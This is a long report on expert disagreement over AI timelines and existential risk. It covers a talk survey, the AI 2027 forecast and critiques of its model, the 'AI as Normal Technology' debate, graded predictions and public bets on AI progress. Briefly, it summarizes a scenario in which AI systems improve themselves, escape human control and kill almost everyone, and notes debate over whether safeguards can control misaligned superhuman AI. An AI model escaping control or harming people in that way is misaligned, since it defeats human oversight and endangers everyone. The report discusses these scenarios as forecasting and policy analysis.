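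The small role of definitions is harder to accept. Subtracting the categories in the table leaves definitions with only about 4% of the root disagreements on existential risk. In Habryka's 2023 dialogue, Erdil's jump to 95% depended on how he read one phrase, and the misunderstanding emerged only because the others asked him about it. Speakers in separate interviews get no such questions. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers leave about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked the extraction of each speaker's reasoning, which is weaker evidence that the comparison between speakers is accurate.

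### What listeners take away

The clearest evidence on audiences comes from a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees anonymously before and after, and 89 of about 180 people answered both surveys.

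The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. It did not ask when AGI would arrive. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
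|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The shift among newcomers is hard to dismiss as chance. Nine of the fifteen changed their answer, and all nine moved up. If up and down were equally likely, the probability of that would be 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. Only two experts moved, both down, and the probability of that would be 1 in 4, so the apparent drop among experts is very weak evidence of a real decline. We can reasonably conclude only that people who knew the subject well moved much less.

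This pattern would be expected if people had already taken account of arguments they had heard before. The four groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the experienced listeners, and after the event they were more worried than the experts. The newcomers had heard the case from one of its leading advocates, and the more experienced people may have recalled replies that Soares didn't cover.

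The study has serious limits, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of them. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. Attendees chose to hear a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey. They may have felt pressure to agree, even anonymously. They also rated their familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed their idea of how much they had known. Nobody surveyed them again months later, so the shift may have faded. A matching talk by a sceptic would show whether newcomers respond to the arguments about AI or to whoever is speaking.

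Written arguments have also done little to change experts' minds. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read articles about AI safety and generally liked them. Their concern about catastrophic risk rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

However, even people who know the subject can have unstable timelines. One participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* wrote that his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked with most recently. After conversations with some colleagues, his median time to superintelligence was measured in decades, while talking with Kokotajlo had a very different effect. His estimates had also become shorter on average over the years. If his experience is common, a person's stated date partly reflects the last good argument they heard, and people who listen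 to only one of Patel's two episodes may settle on a date that the other would have changed.

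## Written exchanges over AI 2027, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the story *AI 2027* together with the estimates and computer code behind it, so critics could rerun the forecast and look for mistakes. Over the next year and a half, the team also wrote an article with two prominent opponents and graded its own predictions. These exchanges were mainly about dates and the pace of progress, though the joint article also touched on safety policy.

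### The scenario and its model

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, AI makes the leading company's software research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. A year later, AI can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the company's model. AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, a short slowdown lets people keep control. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that nearly everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, though not necessarily their median.

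Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method extends METR's 80% time horizon, which they put at 15 minutes in early 2025 with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, until it reaches the task length a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic put that length at a month and a half of human work, while Lifland put it at ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. They added a few months for the system to become cheap and fast, then shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up the research.

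They gave about 45% probability to steady doubling and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The remaining 10% went to slowing growth. If the horizon has to double n times and the first doubling takes T₀, the superexponential wait is

T = T₀ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table applies this to both thresholds, before any speed-up from automated research. A working year is counted as 2,000 hours. The last row changes the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds.

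| Start and threshold | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complicated method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the point when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. It then adds the time needed for AI's time horizon to reach a lower threshold, and an estimated delay for each remaining gap between benchmark tasks and a real engineer's job. Their central estimates were about 18 months for the horizon and 24 for the gaps.

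The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Jurkovic's own median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030 because he thought the model might be wrong or incomplete. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives a median of 2033 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the same document. The forecasters' medians differed by up to five years before any outsider had examined the code.

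### titotal's critique

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, on 19 June 2025. It objects mainly to the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so the curve reaches any required horizon by then. A Reddit user had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and superhuman coders still arrived most often in 2026, with a median of 2035.

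As the table above shows, cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion adds more than 13 years under steady doubling but only eight months under the superexponential curve. METR's measurement of what AI could do in 2025 therefore hardly affects the superexponential result, which depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the 10% by judgment and allowed no uncertainty in it. If they had chosen 5%, the longest possible wait would have been seven and a half years, and with 20% it would have been under two.

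The nanosecond example is somewhat unfair, because nobody would expect an AI that primitive to double its horizon every few months. The more serious problem is that small, plausible changes to the 10% figure move the forecast by years.

titotal also found the arguments for this curve weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies now released models sooner after training them. But if the delay is shrinking, release dates make progress look faster than it really is, so the argument points towards slower growth. They had also suggested that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often finish a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project usually needs an experienced professional.

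Even the "exponential" version accelerates, because the model assumes that AI speeds up research. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the code instead used their own estimates of when AI would match the best human. The team had also promoted the forecast with a graph that its model had not produced.

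To show how little METR's data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that could each be defended, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
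| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

METR's later measurements allow a rough comparison. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about thirteen months after the model with the 15-minute horizon came out. Doubling every seven months, the long-run pace, would have given about 54 minutes. Doubling every 3.5 months, METR's estimate for 2024–25, would have given 3 hours and 17 minutes. The third curve has fit best so far, although METR has since changed its tasks. The two fastest curves look wrong because they required a horizon of at least 250 hours by the middle of 2026. Growth that levels off at ten hours remains possible.

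### What the team conceded

Lifland replied the same day on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, and awarded titotal $500 under a programme that paid people for finding errors. He agreed that the graph was misleading, withdrew the argument about release dates and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. He defended adjusting the RE-Bench estimate by judgment because titotal's unrestricted fit implied that scores would level off at about half of what the benchmark's reference solutions achieve, which he thought made no sense.

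A longer reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), attributes the failure of the backwards test largely to a bug in the code for research speed-ups. Fixing the bug pushed the median for superhuman coders back by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from the time-horizon method, using Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

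That cuts the odds by a factor of almost three, a much larger change than eight weeks of discussion produced in FRI's concerned group in 2023. titotal directly contributed about a third of the 27 months, because Lifland had already revised the model in May after earlier feedback, and its medians were 2029 and 2030 by the time titotal published. These changes were also to the model's output, and Lifland's own median was 2030 throughout.

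Lifland moved further from titotal on the shape of the curve. AI Futures Project concluded that it had given superexponential growth too little weight at 45%, and in the August 2026 interview Lifland gave it about 90%. He argues that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and that steady doubling never reaches infinity. He also thinks that most of the skills needed for a 500-year task are already needed for a 100-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires many new skills.

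The argument depends on whether a time horizon measures how long a task takes a person or how difficult the task inherently is. If it measures human time, an AI that can do everything people can do has an unlimited horizon, but if it measures difficulty, there will always be harder tasks. AI Futures Project uses human time, as METR does. titotal objected that a thousand-year task is so demanding that horizons should not be expected to shoot up to infinity. Even if Lifland is right about very long horizons, his argument doesn't show that the acceleration begins soon. Lifland told AXRP that the method's two biggest limitations were setting the curve's shape and disagreement about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

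If Lifland is right, AI's success rate should fall more slowly with task length as AI gets better at long tasks, so the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons should grow. In METR's formula that ratio is 4^(1/k). It was about 4 for the model with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of around an hour, and at least 5 for Claude Mythos Preview. The increase fits Lifland's view, but the newer figure is at the edge of what METR can measure, and Lifland said that the change was perhaps not happening yet.

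### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a weak model with impressive graphs. They recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and declined to offer a forecast of their own. Lifland agreed about robust plans but thought nobody could choose one without at least a rough distribution. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess how likely AGI is before the degree pays off. Saying that the future is uncertain doesn't help much, because a person who spreads AGI evenly over the next thousand years would choose differently from one who gives some weight to AI executives' forecasts.

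Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum took both sides. One asked which better model people should use instead. Another replied that a formal model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the criticism but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

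Lifland has the better argument about decisions, since people making them still need a probability even if a critic refuses to give one. But titotal was right that the presentation made the forecast look more solid than it was. Because titotal gave no probability of AGI by 2030, nobody can say how far apart the two were or score them later.

### How Lifland's date moved

By January 2026 several newspapers were reporting that the AI 2027 team had postponed its prediction of doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. This exaggerates the change, because these forecasts have a long tail of late dates, which usually puts the median after the most likely year. Lifland also listed his own medians for AGI, which he defines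 as AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Median | Main reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought the field attracts people with short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
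| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the model, and RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Final versions of the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a METR study |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Results from a new model |

In the METR study, experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools than without them. Corrections and this result together added two years to his median in July, and replacing the model added two more. These changes are small compared with the 29 years his median had moved earlier since 2021, mostly because of AI progress. At least one of those earlier changes came partly from the influence of people around him, which neither data nor criticism of a model would correct.

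In January he still put full coding automation a year and a half later than the new model's forecast, and AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and the wider economy.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet and to spread just as gradually, because companies have to find uses for a new technology, reorganize their work and learn to trust it. AI's effects would therefore depend much more on adoption than on what it can do in a laboratory. They think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, just as machines took over most physical work, and that people would then spend more time controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

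Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can accelerate AI research without limit. They think AI gains general ability through feedback from real-world use, and that data from that use accumulates slowly. Their timelines are longer than Erdil's, since they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

In its rebuttal, AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team disputes six of the essay's claims. Two are that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that progress has strict speed limits. A third is that superintelligence is impossible or barely meaningful. The other three concern safety, including whether people can control AI that doesn't share their goals. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compares the two publications and objects to the essay on different grounds, arguing that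 AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet.

Members of the two teams debated each other in public several times. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews, and hard to understand one while committed to the other.

### The joint article

The two teams nevertheless agreed on a good deal. In July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an article from conversations with everyone involved, and both teams rewrote it until they were satisfied. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*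 (2025), published on 12 November, sets out eleven points of agreement.

Six of the eleven points of agreement are about safety and policy, including independent audits and a ban on AI control of critical systems. The other five are mostly forecasts about "strong AGI", defined here as AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is close, but would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade. The table shows where the teams disagree.

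| Subject | Both teams | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Not soon, and not from scaling up models in a lab | More likely than not within ten years |
| Benchmarks | AI could match experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | High scores say little about whether AI can do a job | Some scores are important evidence about automating AI research |
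| Simple errands | AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029 | Fixing this will probably take much longer | Probably fixed within ten years |
| AI improving itself | A secret explosion in ability would be dangerous | Shortages such as real-world data would limit it | Progress would speed up dramatically |
| Controlling AI | Nobody has solved alignment | Other safeguards will help | Other safeguards will fail against superhuman AI |

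The wording makes some of the agreement look stronger than it is. Both teams say it is "possible" for AI to master the benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but a person who gives this a 20% chance and one who gives it 90% could both say so. The only numerical forecasts of AGI are the median years for Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, which were 2030, 2035 and 2033, up from 2028, 2031 and 2031 when *AI 2027* came out. They had moved two to four years closer to their opponents in seven months, though they attribute the change to events and improvements to their model, not to the discussions.

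The agreement also makes the dispute harder to settle. If both sides expect high benchmark scores and unreliable assistants, neither result is evidence against either side. OpenAI's newest model did well on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, but both teams had said such a result was possible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within ten years would show that their view had failed, but that is the event the two sides are trying to forecast, so it can't settle the dispute in advance.

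Narayanan and Kapoor did name one earlier sign, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. The *AI 2027* team expects it to cause rapid acceleration, so both sides would learn something from watching a company that had fully automated its research. They would still have to agree on what counts as automation, a term that misled Erdil in 2023. The two teams wrote that they were developing measurements to distinguish the futures they predict, and a reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would move each side most.

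### Grading the first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concludes that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
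| 80% time horizon | A typical model run ending in superhuman coders in March 2027 | 1.04 times that pace |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion in October |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the team had thought it was at the start |

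The overall figure is 58% to 66% when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across the fifteen individual predictions, which have a median of 84%. The team preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a less direct sign of progress than AI capabilities. For the time horizon, it chose the more favourable of two comparisons. The other, against the mistaken graph that titotal had criticized, showed growth at only 0.66 times the predicted pace.

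At 65% of the scenario's pace, events take about 50% longer. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By August, the team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%.

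Critics mostly attacked the figure for research speed-up, which AI Futures Project calculated had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. One reader pointed out that nearly all the data came from programmers' own impressions, which METR's experiment had shown to be unreliable, and that individual estimates ran from 30% to 700%. AI Futures Project agreed that it needed better data. In comments under an outside assessment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, a team member explained that the 17% figure mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point. Using the original estimate for the start and a revised one for the end makes progress look slower than it was. Dropping this measure would raise the calculated overall pace, but would remove the measure that bears most directly on whether AI can speed up its own development.

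Readers of the LessWrong copy, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, raised other objections. One doubted that success on isolated coding tasks shows much about software engineering. Another argued that nobody can check whether a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Readers also complained about vague wording. The team judged that the leading company was at most two months ahead but did not name it, and had never said how often developers would need to update their models for this to count as "frequently". The team acknowledged that some predictions, such as developers training models to follow a written specification, were already true when it made them.

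Other forecasters made similar errors. Respondents to a survey of predictions for 2025 expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Lifland and Mechanize, Erdil's company, disagree mainly about how much the benchmarks mean, as the two teams did in the joint article, so we can't tell which of them is right about AGI from how well they predicted the scores.

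AI 2027 is least distinctive in its first year. It describes the AI agents of 2025 as impressive but unreliable, which Narayanan and Kapoor would also have expected. The two views diverge when AI starts to automate AI research, so a forecast that is right about 2025 could still be wrong about that automation.

The predictions for the end of 2026 are more demanding, though both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have passed one of them, that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue. Another, from the same typical run that had seemed on schedule in February, is an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks. Reaching that from Claude Mythos Preview's three hours would take more than five doublings in about nine months, at least twice the recent pace, so the horizon will probably fall well short. The team guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it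 would be hard to say with much confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

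## Public bets on AI progress

In their joint article, the *AI 2027* team and its critics could agree on many points without giving probabilities. A bet is stricter because the two sides have to agree on what outcome would settle it and by what date, and whoever is wrong pays.

In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that people treat wild predictions about AI as normal and calls betting the only way left to make anyone take scepticism seriously. He wants to see what AI does now and has no interest in what others believe it will do.

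### What the stakes imply

Someone who risks a stake S to win a prize W breaks even when p × W = (1 − p) × S, where p is the probability of winning. The break-even probability is therefore

p = S / (S + W)

A bettor who risks $100 to win $100 breaks even with a 50% chance of winning, and one who risks $300 to win $100 breaks even at 75%. Accepting a bet shows only that the bettor puts their chance of winning above the break-even point, possibly far above it. Even that assumes the bettor cares about the money, which is doubtful for people who bet a few hundred dollars in public to prove they mean what they say.

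### Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

In April 2022, a forum post claimed that there was more than a 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. In reply, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Both were sceptical of short timelines in 2022, but in the 2025 podcasts Barnett argued for short timelines while Besiroglu and Erdil argued for long ones.

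They listed seven conditions and bet that AI would meet no more than one of them by the deadline. The conditions measured progress on specific tasks, and both men thought AI could meet them well before AGI. The table also gives Barnett's opinion of each condition some months later.

| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
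| A single training run that costs $1 billion or uses over 10^30 operations | The existing trend would get there if it lasted another three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need no real insight |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Programs could pass the test without being correct |
| Olympiad gold, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
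| A robot that handles the dishes reliably at nearly human speed | Still a good prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in their lives |

Two people accepted. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, staked $500 against the pair's $500 on a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against another $500 from the pair on a deadline of 1 January 2030. To expect to at least break even, Tomás B. had to think AI was at least 50% likely to meet two of the conditions in time, and Helm-Burger at least 75%.

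Those figures are easier to reach than they sound, because AI had to meet only two of the seven conditions. If the conditions were independent and equally likely, Tomás B. would break even with a 23% chance for each, because 1 − 0.77⁷ − 7 × 0.23 × 0.77⁶ is about 50%. Helm-Burger would need 34% for each. The conditions were not independent, since better language models would help with several of them, but somebody could think each one unlikely and still have good reason to take the bet.

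Readers objected that the offer didn't contradict the post it answered. A person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could easily give the conditions less than 75%, and so could agree with the post but decline the bet. Barnett replied that the tasks would be trivial for AGI, and that he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while AI still couldn't drive well or do word problems. The post's author answered that AI might become dangerous through extraordinary skill at software engineering, with little improvement in its understanding of the physical world. That is a fair defence of the short timeline, though it doesn't address the bet's mathematical tasks. The author retracted the post anyway and regretted that it hadn't been constructive.

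Barnett also thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet. Taking it was consistent with that view, because at those odds he and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

### How Barnett came to concede

Less than three months later, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the dataset and read the problems himself. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions, including those of the researchers who built it, and on a few hard examples in blog posts. Many of the problems were simple enough for an ordinary calculation program to solve. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so it was weak evidence of what the best models could do.

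Barnett now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even points, so by his own estimates he could expect no profit from either bet. A reader offered him a second bet at the same odds with a harder task in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he had been careless the first time and didn't want to spend time finding a good replacement.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the earlier deadline. He hadn't clearly lost, because the terms required more than 80% in every MMLU subject, and OpenAI had shown that GPT-4 averaged 86.4% but not that it met this condition. Barnett thought that if he won now, it would probably be on a technicality, and he didn't want to spend years hearing people declare victory early. Besiroglu didn't concede until 23 December.

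Barnett and Helm-Burger had $1,000 at risk between them, so if they staked equal amounts, Barnett stood to lose $500. Helm-Burger planned to spend any winnings on equipment for AI safety research, and reserved the right to return the money if the world turned out better than he expected.

The concession was also correct on the literal terms. Google's Olympiad medal in July 2025 met one condition, and AI had already passed the MATH threshold. About three years after the offer, a reader found that AI had met all the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but the dishwashing robot and Tesla conditions had not been met.

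### Whether the bet changed his dates

Barnett's timeline shortened mostly before he conceded. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, down from around 2070, and a most likely year of about 2035. He counted AI as transformative once the world economy grew by more than 30% in a year, or something comparably significant happened.

He gave several reasons for the change. Because of ChatGPT, he now thought long chains of reasoning were less of an obstacle for language models than he had believed. He had built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and he trusted it more than his intuition. He had also underestimated how much companies might spend on training, and he cut the delay he expected from regulation from 20 years to between 3 and 10. His last reason was that nearly everyone else was moving towards earlier dates. He did not list losing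 a bet as a reason.

After Barnett conceded, a reader argued that he should shorten his timeline again, since he had just lost a bet against short timelines. Barnett disagreed. He said that if AGI meant scoring very well on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically changing human life, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047, and war, regulation or other setbacks could still delay that change. In Epoch's debate two years later, his median for 30% growth was 20 years away or slightly more, which is close to his earlier estimate of 2047.

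The bet did force Barnett to re-examine his predictions, and he was "quite shocked" to find mistakes he had missed in almost every condition. This is the clearest case so far of a bet exposing bad reasoning, and it worked within months because he had set a numerical threshold on a test and someone then met it. However, the error was about benchmarks, which he never thought were much of a guide to when the economy would be transformed. The short-timeline forecasters' win was therefore weaker evidence against his long-run view than it seemed at the time.

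### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, who debated Kokotajlo in 2025, had been offering bets for years. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how close AI was to human ability. On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage listed ten tasks, and Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

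| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions |
| | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text |
| | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, without inventing facts |
| | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
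| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| | Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user |
| Best in the world | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with almost no human help |
| | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with almost no human help |
| | Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with almost no human help |
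| | Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage's break-even probability is therefore 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short to break even, so his acceptance is consistent with any confidence from 9% to 100%. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds, which they say reflect Brundage's strong confidence. The odds are therefore useful mainly as a lower limit on Brundage's confidence.

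Under a later pledge, both men will donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the stakes are smaller than they look. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000 but picks the charity himself, so he is betting on who controls the money. If he would have given away the $20,000 anyway, he still needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, because he is risking control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000. But if Marcus picks a charity that Brundage also likes, Brundage loses very little by being wrong.

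### How hard eight of ten is

Brundage wins only if AI fails at no more than two of the tasks. Three of them require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel quality, so AI must succeed on at least one of these even if it manages all the others. If the other seven were certain and success on these three was independent, each of the three would need a probability of 55% to give Brundage a 91% chance of winning, because 1 − 0.45³ is about 0.91. If AI would instead manage either all three or none, each would need a probability of 91%.

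The judging rules help Brundage somewhat. He and Marcus will choose a panel of judges together, and the judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not qualify. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the outcome wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

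After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men limited the mathematics task to proofs that rely only on results in existing computer-checked libraries, or that can be traced back to them with limited extra reading. To pass, the AI must translate all 20 papers. That is strict, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The 54 people who answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At those odds, Brundage's expected loss on the original terms would be about $16,300 (0.83 × $20,000 − 0.17 × $2,000). Metaculus forecasters were much more confident about single tasks with a later deadline, giving a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and a 90% chance that it would translate proofs. They mainly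 doubted that AI would do so many of the tasks, including the prize-winning ones, by the end of 2027.

Assuming Brundage's probability was 91%, he would gain about 2.4 bits over the Metaculus crowd if he won his bet and lose about 3.2 if he didn't, under the scoring that Yudkowsky and Christiano used for their Olympiad bet. The Olympiad bet was worth at most one bit. Because Brundage was so confident, the outcome of his bet is informative about his judgment, whatever Marcus privately believes.

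### Where the tasks stand

In 2025, Brundage forecast something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027, with very big developments before then. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent review of many people's forecasts, Taylor agreed that no AI could do four of the tasks but thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

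AI has improved quickly since then, most visibly on the video-game task. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 suggests that AI can now learn small, unfamiliar games, but the bet requires it to learn almost any new game. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast an 80% chance that AI would play Pokémon, or a game about as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, which is an easier target than the bet's.

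The cost rule may be Brundage's best chance of winning, since judges could decide that a film-watching or obituary-writing system was feasible before anyone had built one. Judges would find it much harder to use that discretion in his favour for a paradigm-shifting discovery, because scientists usually need years to recognize one.

### Kapor and Kurzweil

Another well-known bet dates from 2002, when Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each staked $10,000, so each breaks even at a 50% chance of winning. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. They made the bet through Long Bets, a Long Now Foundation site that collects stakes in advance.

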